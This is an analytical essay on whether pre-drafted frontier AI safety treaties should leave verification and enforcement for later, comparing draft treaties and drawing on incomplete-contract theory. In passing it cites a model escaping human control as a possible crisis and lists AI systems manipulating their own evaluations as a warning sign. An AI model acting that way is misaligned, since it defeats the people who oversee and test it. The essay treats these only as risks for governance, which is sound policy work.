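# Should pre-drafted frontier AI safety agreements leave verification and enforcement for later?

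## What is a pre-drafted AI safety agreement, and what can it leave open?

A pre-drafted AI safety agreement is a treaty or other international text completed before governments have the political will to adopt it, and kept ready for when they do. It usually covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several drafts exist. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, later wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It is meant for a world whose leaders have "woken up" to smarter-than-human AI, and MIRI does not predict that anyone would pass it tomorrow.

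Anyone who writes such a text has to decide how much to specify about how governments would detect cheating, who would rule on it and what the consequences would be. Governments fight hardest over these clauses, and one option is to leave them for later.

### The Chatham House proposal

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from Chatham House, a policy institute in London, states that option most clearly. It starts from the premise that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argues that a crisis might change both positions, for instance if AI failures froze financial markets or a model escaped human control.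 But the opportunity would be brief, because attention would shift and entrenched interests would reassert themselves.

They therefore advise preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements now, much as a draft was ready for years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. They set three conditions. States must fix the core of the agreement, its scope and function, in advance. The text must be modular, so that governments can pick the parts that fit the crisis and adjust them afterwards. Those who carry out the agreement must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, alone or alongside new ones.

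The paper also suggests that drafting can go ahead in calm times while governments leave "complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty limitations" to a later phase of approval and entry into force. Burden-sharing is about who pays and who gives up what, and sovereignty limitations are about how far a government must let others inspect or overrule it.

This is in tension with the condition about a fixed core, which requires states to align at the "zero draft" stage on the main obligations, the language and the implementation mechanisms, and also, "in general terms", on how to manage compliance and enforcement. The two passages can be reconciled if states agree on an outline now and the detail later, but the paper never specifies how much outline is enough. "The parties shall establish a compliance committee" and "a party that exceeds the limit loses access to imported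 chips" are both general terms, but the second settles much more about enforcement.

Wilkinson and colleagues advise relying on existing mechanisms, but they also write that most international institutions lack the enforcement mechanisms needed to constrain states and companies in AI. And if approval happens in the middle of a crisis, decision-makers will face the hardest questions in the weeks when they have the least time for them, which ready-made drafts were supposed to prevent.

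### How a treaty comes to bind

Whether so much can be left to an approval phase depends on how states make treaties. Most of the rules come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980).

Negotiators start from a draft. When they finish, the negotiating states adopt the text, which settles its form and content. Adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the treaty or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote of those present. States then authenticate the text, usually by signing or initialling it. After that, no state can change the wording on its own, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*.

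If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind a state to its terms. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, and it creates one duty, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a ban on very large training runs and then rushed to complete one before ratifying would arguably violate this duty.

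A state that ratifies a treaty consents to be bound by it. The interval between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not be in force, because most multilateral treaties take effect only once a fixed number of states have consented, and some require particular states to be among them. The 1969 convention, for example, did not enter into force until January 1980, and a companion convention of 1986 was still not in force when the UN published its guide in 1999. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

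Negotiation ends when the text is adopted. A government deciding whether to ratify can then accept or decline the finished text. It may attach a reservation, which reduces its duties by excluding or altering some provisions for that state, but a reservation cannot add a system of inspections. So "deferring enforcement to entry into force" can mean one of two things. Governments may delay adoption until they have settled enforcement, in which case the real bargaining still takes place during the crisis. Or they may adopt a text that leaves enforcement open, in which case the text must provide a way to settle it later.

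### The parts of one rule

In everyday speech, "enforcement" covers several things that drafters can postpone separately. A limit on training compute shows the difference. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is a rough measure of how capable the model will be. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, ends by recommending a limit of this type, under which developers could exceed a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight.

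The obligation is the limit itself. Each party promises that nobody under its jurisdiction will train a model above the threshold without permission.

Verification is how the other parties check compliance. They might inspect data centres, track shipments of advanced chips or audit developers. The 2025 proposal relies on audits of models, information security and company governance.

A compliance procedure sets the rules for judging a suspected violation. Suppose inspectors find that a large computing cluster drew enough power for a forbidden training run, and the host government replies that the cluster was simulating the weather. The procedure settles who decides which account is right, what evidence counts, how long the accused government has to answer, and whether it can vote on its own case.

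The sanction is the consequence of a finding of breach, such as trade measures or the loss of benefits under the treaty. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a short summary of the 2025 proposal, describes an international network of government AI safety institutes that would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This would give one network much of the responsibility for verification, judgment and consequences, which many treaties keep separate.

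Someone who proposes to "defer enforcement" may mean postponing any or all of verification, the procedure and the sanctions. Which parts are postponed matters. If a treaty has good verification but no sanctions, governments can still learn of a breach and respond in their own ways. Severe sanctions without verification are hard to use, because governments can't be confident that a breach has occurred.

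### Five ways to leave a matter open

Drafters can leave an issue unsettled in at least five ways. The table illustrates each with invented clauses on the sanctions for breaking a compute limit.

| Device | What the treaty might contain | What remains if later talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing on sanctions | General treaty law only |
| Vague wording | "Parties shall take appropriate measures against a breach" | Each government decides what is appropriate |
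| Promise to negotiate | "Parties shall agree on sanctions within two years" | A limit without sanctions |
| Delegation to a body | "The council shall adopt sanctions by a two-thirds vote" | The council can still act, if it can find the votes |
| Trigger clause | "Chip exports to a party stop 30 days after inspectors report a breach" | The full sanction, once the event occurs |

Recent diplomatic agreements on AI often leave out how they will be carried out. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how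 this will work.

If a binding treaty doesn't specify what happens after a breach, Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies by default. It lets parties suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, according to the copy kept by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO). That remedy may be adequate for a trade treaty, but it is a poor one for a limit on dangerous AI, because the injured parties respond by giving up the limit themselves, which leaves everyone less safe.

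A domestic example of vague wording is the one-page safety agreement that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House in late September 2026. They promised partnerships with outside auditors and "robust internal controls" against hacking. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) records no stated consequences for a company that ignores the pledge, which Trump called "morally binding". The agreement thus combines vague commitments with silence about what happens if companies break them, and real texts often mix devices in this way.

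Promises to negotiate vary in strength. Miotti's draft sets a definite compute cap but leaves the agency that would enforce it to later negotiations. A promise to talk is weaker still. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the two governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, but neither government promised that the exchange would produce anything.

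A treaty can delegate a decision to an institution that can keep revising it. Under *Article II* of the MIRI draft, the agency the treaty would create can help elaborate and modify which activities count as dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for keeping detail out of the main text. Some of its specifics are in separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency, as MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges. MIRI nonetheless kept its best-guess numbers in the treaty to make the draft feel concrete.

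With a trigger clause, unlike the other devices, the drafters settle the substance now and leave only the timing open. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend something similar, "red lines", which are types or levels of AI risk that governments agree in advance not to accept. Crossing one would activate a set protocol, such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. Governments would then have to agree on whether anyone had crossed the line, which could take a long time with AI. A clause that depends on inspectors' findings is also of little use if the drafters have postponed the inspections.

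### Two predictions

Supporters of deferral expect it to bring a working agreement sooner. Governments have less to agree on before they sign, so they are more likely to conclude a text during a brief opportunity, and they can then negotiate the rest within an existing institution. The UN's guide offers some general support for this view. It says that protocols are simpler and quicker to make when states have first concluded a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves specific rules to the protocols. The blog post *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* similarly argues that unclear technical details are no obstacle to negotiating a treaty. It also expresses doubt that the proposals now in circulation will determine the contents of a real one. If that is right, deferral may still be sensible, but drafting early loses much of its benefit.

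The rival prediction is that deferring verification and enforcement would make the agreement ineffective. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs enforceable limits, because restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A government without that confidence might refuse to sign, sign and carry on as before, or hold back alone. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI draft, the speaker calls verifiability very important for such treaties "to actually go through". On this view, verification helps make agreement possible, so postponing it would delay agreement. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, write more cautiously that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two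 countries.

The short life of a crisis is also a reason to settle inspections early, not only a reason to defer them. If governments will accept intrusive inspections only while they are frightened, and they spend that period agreeing on obligations, the talks on inspections will begin after the fear has gone. As an example of what a finished agreement can lack, Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted after COVID-19. Critical guidance, including on fair access to vaccines, is either absent from it or non-binding.

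Some campaigners reject deferral. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. With weeks left before that deadline, the United States and China have a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. Supporters of deferral can fairly reply that demanding everything at once has so far produced very little.

Testing the predictions requires a standard for whether an agreement works. If only signatures counted, deferring verification and enforcement would easily be the better approach. A reasonable standard is that the agreement is in force for the states that matter (for frontier AI, at least the United States and China), that a serious breach would probably be discovered, and that a breach would leave the offender worse off.

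By that standard, evidence for the first prediction includes treaties whose parties left verification or sanctions open and then settled them within a useful time, especially if similar negotiations that insisted on full enforcement took longer or collapsed. It also includes states that met their obligations before those terms were settled. Evidence for the second includes treaties that have been in force for decades without the promised mechanisms, parties that used their vote to block those mechanisms, secret violations that inspections would probably have caught, and states that stayed out because they could not check on the others.

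Simply counting how often treaties with gaps succeed or fail will mislead, though. Negotiators tend to postpone enforcement when it is contentious, so these treaties may do badly because their subjects were hard from the start, and the alternative may have been no treaty. We can learn more by comparing similar agreements and examining how gaps were closed, including whether there was a deadline, who could vote, and what a government lost by stalling.

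## How much enforcement do existing AI treaty drafts contain?

The texts written so far differ widely in how much enforcement they contain. One would permit military strikes on data centres. Another, which twenty governments and the European Union have signed, provides for meetings of its parties but no penalties.

When Miotti proposed a cap on training compute in 2023, there had been "few attempts to draft concrete proposals". The most detailed proposal since then is the full version of the MIRI draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with a commentary on each article. The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would pause work on a model if government AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable.

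That review also summarises two proposals for framework conventions. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others wrote one in 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas suggested a hybrid that is specific where states already agree and open elsewhere. The table compares these four with the Council of Europe's convention, the first international AI treaty designed to be legally binding.

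| Text | What it fixes | What it postpones |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training limits, chip registers, inspections, deadlines for answering accusations, permitted responses to a breach | Technical annexes, final numbers, methods for checking a ban on research |
| Conditional treaty | Audits of models and developers, a pause when risk is unacceptable | The threshold, the meaning of "unacceptable", who inspects, any penalty for a state |
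| CIGI framework convention | Broad aims, tiers of risk, a joint international laboratory | Detailed rules, in nine possible protocols |
| Villalobos and Maas hybrid | Verification machinery, an institution to run it, duties that states already accept | Duties on which agreement or technical knowledge is lacking |
| Council of Europe convention | General principles, duties for public authorities, a conference of the parties | How each party deals with private companies |

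### Who checks

Scher and colleagues wrote verification into the main articles because they expect the parties to distrust each other. They argue that if declarations were voluntary, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their draft therefore requires each party to register its large clusters of AI chips and bring them into declared facilities. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, and either country can refuse. Both governments continue their own intelligence gathering, and the treaty's technical body must share everything it learns with them. Parties also offer asylum to whistleblowers, a protection that nuclear safeguards lack.

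Even this draft leaves some verification for later. It bans research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but a division of the technical body has to work out how to check compliance. The text only lists possible methods, such as interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

The timetable also leaves a gap. The limits on training apply once the treaty is in force, but governments have 120 days to register and consolidate their chips. For up to four months, each side would have to halt its largest training runs while relying mostly on its own intelligence about the other. This has some justification, since the biggest data centres are hard to hide and Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate them within days or weeks. Still, the draft defers a small part of verification, even though it goes further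 than the others to avoid doing so.

The conditional treaty names several ways to check compliance, including customs records, remote monitoring and inspections. *International Agreements on AI Safety* does not specify who would inspect, suggesting only that an international institution "may be beneficial". The choice of inspector matters because a government that inspects its own companies gives a rival very little assurance, however good its methods are.

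Villalobos and Maas advise states to specify the verification and implementation mechanisms at the start, and to create an institution to run them, even if some of the obligations remain loose. This is nearly the opposite of what Chatham House suggested. An inspectorate that already has staff, funding and a right of access can take on a new rule as soon as states agree on it. But it may have little to inspect until then, and governments may be reluctant to grant access before they know what inspectors will look for.

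### Who decides whether there was a breach

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another of cheating notifies that government and the treaty's institutions. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because AI develops quickly. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host then has 24 hours to open the site.

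The draft's weak point is its council, which would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. The draft has no rule that excludes a member from voting on its own case, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention has the opposite default. Under it, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Scher and colleagues justify their council on the grounds that the two countries dominate AI and that a small body can act quickly. These are reasonable grounds for giving both countries a veto over changes to the rules, but much weaker grounds for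 letting each veto an inspection of itself.

The draft's compliance procedure would therefore bind smaller countries more tightly than the two countries whose companies lead in AI. Against those two, it depends on inspectors stationed in declared facilities and on what each government's spies can find. These may be enough to discover a large violation, but they would help less with a secret project at an undeclared site, which challenge inspections are meant to find.

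Under the conditional treaty, work on a model may continue only if an AI safety institute is convinced that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. These institutes are mostly national bodies. The review notes that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so other countries would have to accept its results. An American institute would then decide whether American companies had to stop, and Chinese bodies would decide for Chinese companies. At the time of the review, China had no official national institute, and five organisations together did similar work.

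There is also no rule for what happens if two institutes disagree, which they easily could because the science is immature. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. In practice, a pause that depends on "unacceptable risk" leaves a great deal to the judgment of a government with an interest in the outcome, even though it resembles a trigger clause.

### What happens to a violator

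If the MIRI draft's council finds a breach, it can demand extra monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII goes much further by allowing any party with credible evidence of a dangerous project to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, governments should try measures such as sanctions and visa bans first. The council reviews an action but does not have to approve it beforehand, so a violator could not use a veto to block the other side's response.

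Arms control agreements often leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows what to expect. Written rules also let them set limits, such as a ban on using an AI violation as a pretext for taking territory.

The first problem with this is legal. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and the draft would extend the right to pre-emptive action against states that never joined. MIRI acknowledges that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". The second problem is credibility. The threat of an air strike might deter a weaker state, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a far worse disaster than the one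 it was trying to prevent.

To discourage withdrawal, the draft also requires a departing state to give a year's notice and, during that year, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues were thinking of North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a nuclear weapon. They admit that sanctions failed to stop it, and a government determined to build superintelligence might refuse to dismantle anything.

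The conditional treaty has nothing comparable. Each state is responsible for pausing dangerous projects in its own territory, and the recommended provisions include no penalty for a state that lets them continue. This is surprising, because *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties have been more effective when they deal with trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. It also names trade and benefit-sharing as the most promising incentives, but its list of provisions includes neither.

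A proposal by Robert Trager and others shows how a trade penalty might work. An international body would certify whether a country's AI rules met agreed standards. To keep their own certificates, countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions would not require a new vote each time, and they would apply to countries that stayed out as well as those that cheated. The scheme would put heavy pressure on countries that depend on American or Chinese technology, but less on the United States and China, which would have to accept it before it could have much force.

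### Why the authors postpone what they do

Some of the postponement comes from technical uncertainty. Nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so both the MIRI draft and the conditional treaty let a technical body change the thresholds. The MIRI draft allows the head of that body to tighten the rules immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A limit remains in force whether or not the council approves the change.

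Political disagreement is another reason, and it matters more in the framework conventions. Villalobos and Maas worry that separate treaties on different AI problems would fragment the law. A single convention could cover safety, research and benefit sharing, with looser duties where governments are not ready for precise ones. They recognise that such a convention might be too broad, and propose listing the later protocols, with a timetable, in the original text. They would also offer economic benefits, such as market access, to states that join.

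The CIGI proposal is more specific than the word "framework" might suggest. Developers could build models above a "tolerable" level of risk only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody could build models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. But the proposal describes these levels rather than defining them by measurement, so two governments could both accept a ban on unacceptable risk while disagreeing about whether it covered any model then in development. That would make the convention easier to sign, and it would leave the hardest argument to whichever body had to apply the terms.

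Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their agreement, because the political will for the full one is lacking. The staged version begins with confidence-building and transparency and adds heavier obligations as support grows. They think this is closer to how arms control has developed and lets governments act before they are willing to stop AI development.

This kind of staging differs from deferred enforcement because Scher and colleagues would postpone both the burdensome restraint and the means of enforcing it, while the version Chatham House floated could postpone enforcement alone. Staging requires less trust in the early years but also provides less protection then. Scher and colleagues warn that delay could make inspections that are feasible now infeasible by the time governments want them, because AI chips will spread, secret facilities may appear and better algorithms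 will let developers do more with less hardware.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these texts that governments have adopted. The Council is a 46-member human rights organisation, separate from the European Union. The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and was not meant to restrain frontier AI development. It is useful here mainly for showing how governments behave when a treaty requires little enforcement.

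The convention's follow-up mechanism is a Conference of the Parties, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Governments can use it to discuss how the convention is working, but they have no inspectors or agreed sanctions. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. These exceptions could include much of what one government would most want to know about another's AI programme.

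The convention is also loose on private companies. Its main duties cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Parties have chosen differently, according to the declarations in the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a record kept by the Dutch government. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will apply the obligations through its existing AI Act. Since private companies build most frontier models, a safety treaty with the same option would leave its central obligation to each government's discretion.

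The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. By late October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories. China had not signed, and only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

The convention was still not in force. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, five parties must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and it then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The European Union is not a member state, so at least three members and one other party still had to ratify. Even if they all ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect until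 April 2027.

Light enforcement seems to have helped the convention gain signatures, but two years later the treaty was still not in force. This is some evidence against expecting light enforcement to bring a working agreement sooner. The delay doesn't show that stricter terms would have worked better, since parliaments are often slow and governments have little reason to hurry over a convention that changes little. The European Union's ratification fits that explanation, because the EU already had a law it could use to carry out its duties concerning private companies. A frightening AI accident might make ratification much faster, but the treaty would still not provide for inspectors.

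### Does enforcement have to come first?

Some advocates of an AI treaty argue that exact terms can wait if governments share a clear goal. Trade negotiators often agree in principle to trade more, then discover what the other side will concede as they bargain. The nuclear powers wanted to avoid nuclear war, and over several decades concluded separate treaties on testing, proliferation and the size of their arsenals. On this view, the pandemic treaty talks went badly because governments never agreed on what the treaty was supposed to achieve, and detail was missing for the same reason.

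Wagman, who previously led work on risk at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, makes the opposing case that neither side can safely hold back unless it is confident that the other is holding back too. A shared fear of catastrophe does not remove that problem, because each government could sincerely want both sides to stop and still prefer to continue if it thought the other was cheating.

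Wagman's demands are more modest than they may sound. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing much more AI research on their own or getting better at manipulating their evaluations, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. They would not have to negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of AI development.

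The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different decisions. The first is about when governments can start negotiating, and perhaps when they can sign. Wagman's is about when they can safely hold back. A government can join talks, or promise to report accidents, without knowing everything its rival is doing, but it would need far more confidence before it stopped its most advanced training runs. People who want to begin with shared goals generally accept that verification must be possible, but they deny that negotiators need the details before they begin.

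The main conflict is over treaties that impose burdensome limits immediately and leave inspections for later. Governments had almost the same argument about atomic weapons in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to eliminate them. Under the American Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after an international authority had working controls, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet counterproposal put the prohibition and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls to follow. The talks failed, and there was no global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968.

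Mistrust was so deep, and the Soviet Union so intent on building its own bomb, that perhaps no sequence would have worked. But the episode shows that governments can share a goal without agreeing on the order of steps, and that the order can be what they care about most. For an AI agreement, much depends on what states have to give up before the verification and enforcement clauses are in place. A duty to notify other governments of a serious accident could reasonably start before there were inspectors, but a ban on large training runs could start that early only if each side's own intelligence was already good enough to catch the other cheating. The MIRI draft relies on this for its first 120 days.

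## Why would parties leave terms out of a contract on purpose?

Treaty drafters usually leave inspections or penalties open because governments disagree or don't yet know enough. Businesses leave gaps too, even when both sides are competent and want the deal. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party must do in every situation that matters. Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) gives the example of the US Department of State, whose mandate is to promote the country's "long-range security and well-being" but doesn't specify what to do in which circumstances.

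The theory grew out of questions about suppliers, research labs and tariffs. Its main papers don't discuss AI, so applying their results to a clause on inspecting AI developers is an inference.

### When a term is worth writing

Before two parties can add a term, they have to foresee the situation, work out what should happen, bargain over it and find the words. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, note that for unlikely situations these costs may exceed the benefit. As a rule of thumb, a term is worth writing if

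p × g > c

where p is the probability that the situation arises, g is the gain from having settled it in advance, and c is the cost of writing the term.

Suppose a museum is borrowing a painting, and its lawyers are considering a clause on who pays for storage if a strike closes the port. The clause would cost $5,000 to negotiate and would save $100,000 in legal fees and delay if a strike happened. If the chance of a strike is 2%, the clause is worth $2,000 on average, and the museum should leave it out. If the chance is 10%, the clause is worth $10,000 and should go in. The saving also depends on what would happen without the clause. If the two museums could settle the matter in one phone call, the clause would save little, however likely a strike was.

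For treaties, c can be very large. Horn, Maggi and Staiger (2006) point out in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* that the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement took about eight years to negotiate and fills some 24,000 pages, yet is still extremely incomplete. Governments had by then argued about subsidies for more than 50 years without finding a concise definition of one.

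By the same arithmetic, a clause on inspecting AI developers could be worth writing even if a serious dispute is unlikely, because so much would depend on settling one quickly. But c includes delay. If governments remain willing to sign for only a few weeks, they might lose the whole agreement by holding out for the clause. Drafting in advance saves time on wording, but the governments still have to consent.

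### What the parties know and what they can prove

Some terms are easy to write but hard to enforce, because a party can know something without being able to prove it. Economists call conduct observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider such as a court. Scott and Triantis quote an example from Oliver Hart, a leading contract theorist, about one of his own books. Anyone could judge the book's quality by reading it, but Hart and his publisher would have struggled to prove in court whether it met an agreed standard. His royalties therefore depended on sales, which are easier to verify.

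Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, argue that contracts have gaps partly because parties often can't describe future situations in enough detail for a court to tell later which one occurred.

Scott and Triantis think economists draw the line between verifiable and unverifiable conduct too sharply. A court in a contract dispute weighs each side's evidence and only has to decide which account is more likely. They imagine a seller who can save $200 by finishing a product with an ordinary veneer when the contract requires a premium one. If a court finds a breach, the seller owes $400. The buyer has used the product by the time of the trial, so the court sometimes gets it wrong. If it finds against a seller who cheated 75% of the time and an honest one less than 25% of the time, cheating costs the seller $300 in expected damages and honesty costs less than $100.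 The difference is more than the $200 saved, so the seller uses the premium veneer even though the court is unreliable. The premium version is worth $400 more to the buyer and costs $200 more to make, so the two sides together gain $200, and the promise is worth having if a trial would cost them less than that in total.

Intelligence agencies face a version of Hart's problem. They might be confident that a foreign developer had exceeded a training limit but unable to prove it without exposing a source. If the veneer example carries over, inspectors could turn some of that knowledge into usable evidence, even if they sometimes made mistakes. They would have to be much more likely to accuse a cheat than an honest developer, and the penalty would have to be large enough for that difference to matter.

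### Rigid rules and missing policies

Horn and colleagues ask which gaps governments should leave in an agreement when every extra detail takes resources to add. In their model, two countries trade with each other, and each can set import taxes and domestic policies such as subsidies and sales taxes. Without an agreement, each taxes imports too heavily, because buying less from abroad pushes down the price it pays foreign producers. Conditions may also change after they sign. For instance, demand for imports may rise, or a product may turn out to cause more pollution than expected.

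The agreement's cost rises with each policy it covers and each changing condition it takes into account. If each policy adds 1 and each condition adds 2, an agreement that fixes one tariff rate and one subsidy rate costs 2. Letting the tariff vary with pollution raises the cost to 4.

Governments can reduce these costs in two ways. They can write rigid rules that stay the same whatever happens, or they can leave a policy out and let each government decide, which Horn and colleagues call discretion. When adding detail costs almost nothing, the best agreement is complete. As costs rise, it becomes rigid, discretionary or both, and eventually no agreement is worth writing.

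Which policy the governments leave out matters a great deal. An agreement that limits domestic subsidies but not import taxes is no better than no agreement, since each government can still overtax imports. Fixing the tariff alone is also useless if a government can impose the same charge as a sales tax on imported goods. Leaving a policy unrestricted does less harm when it is a poor substitute for the restricted one, or when the country is too small to affect world prices. Horn and colleagues think this helps explain why trade agreements restricted tariffs first and domestic subsidies only later, when trade had grown and governments had more to gain from misusing subsidies.

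The two kinds of gap also affect each other. If the main uncertainty is about pollution, a fixed tariff does less damage when governments can still adjust their domestic taxes, because they will tend to adjust them in the right direction. If the main uncertainty is about demand for imports, combining the two gaps does more harm. A government that imports more has a stronger incentive to misuse the policies it controls, and a fixed tariff can't rise to reduce that incentive.

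An inspection clause for AI might cover large training runs but omit research on cheaper training methods. Developers could then shift their effort to that research, much as governments can replace a tariff with a sales tax. In the model, covering an activity with a rigid rule is better than omitting it when substitution is this easy. This suggests that a crude rule for inspecting both activities would be better than a sophisticated rule for inspecting only one.

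But the model can't justify postponing enforcement, because Horn and colleagues assume that governments' promises are perfectly enforceable. Their results concern how detailed the obligations should be and don't show that an agreement can work without a way to detect or punish a breach.

### Leaving room to respond

Parties can benefit from leaving a term out even when writing it would cost nothing. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, show that when some conduct can't be verified, it is often best to leave other conduct unspecified too, even if a court could verify it. The reason, according to the economist Rasmusen, is that a party otherwise vulnerable to the other's opportunism can use the missing term as a threat.

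Suppose a homeowner wants a new kitchen this year and a new bathroom next year. Careful work on the kitchen would cost the builder an extra $2,000. The homeowner and the builder can both see whether the work is careful, but neither could prove it in court. The builder would make a $3,000 profit on the bathroom.

If the contract guarantees both jobs, the builder can save $2,000 on the kitchen and still get the bathroom. If it covers only the kitchen, the homeowner can wait to see the result before offering the second job, so the builder does better by spending the $2,000. A court could easily have enforced a promise about the bathroom, but making that promise would have removed the homeowner's only way to reward good work. Leaving it out works only if the homeowner can see the quality and the builder believes the homeowner would hire someone else after poor work.

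Precise terms can also distort effort. Rasmusen notes that parties may leave out things they can observe because they fear focusing incentives too heavily on whatever the contract includes. For example, a salesman paid only on commission has little reason to spend an afternoon helping a colleague.

*More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2023) offers a newer explanation. When a contract specifies what happens in one situation, the parties have less to argue about if that situation arises. But the agreed outcome also becomes a reference point, which can make negotiation harder in situations the contract doesn't cover.

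Suppose inspectors could count an AI developer's chips but couldn't prove that its staff had answered their questions honestly. Bernheim and Whinston's result suggests that a treaty might then avoid guaranteeing future chip exports, so that the supplying government could restrict them in response to evasive answers. This is a reason to leave some consequences flexible, but a poor reason to postpone inspections, because a government can't respond to conduct it doesn't know about.

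### What a request reveals

A party may also leave out a term because asking for it would reveal private information. *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling* (Spier, 1992) models a principal, such as an employer, who knows something the other party doesn't. If terms are costly to write or enforce, leaving one out can signal something about the principal. Spier proves that contracts are then more incomplete than they would be if both parties had the same information.

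A shop owner hiring a manager could include a clause on how to wind up the business. The clause would cost $1,000 to write and would save $10,000 if the shop closed. For a healthy shop with a 5% chance of closing, the clause is worth only $500, so the owner leaves it out. For a struggling shop with a 40% chance of closing, it is worth $4,000.

The struggling owner should therefore ask for the clause, unless the manager would work out why the owner wants it. If the manager would then demand $5,000 more in pay, the owner would lose more by asking than the clause is worth. So the owner doesn't ask, and the contract doesn't cover closure in the case where the clause would have been useful.

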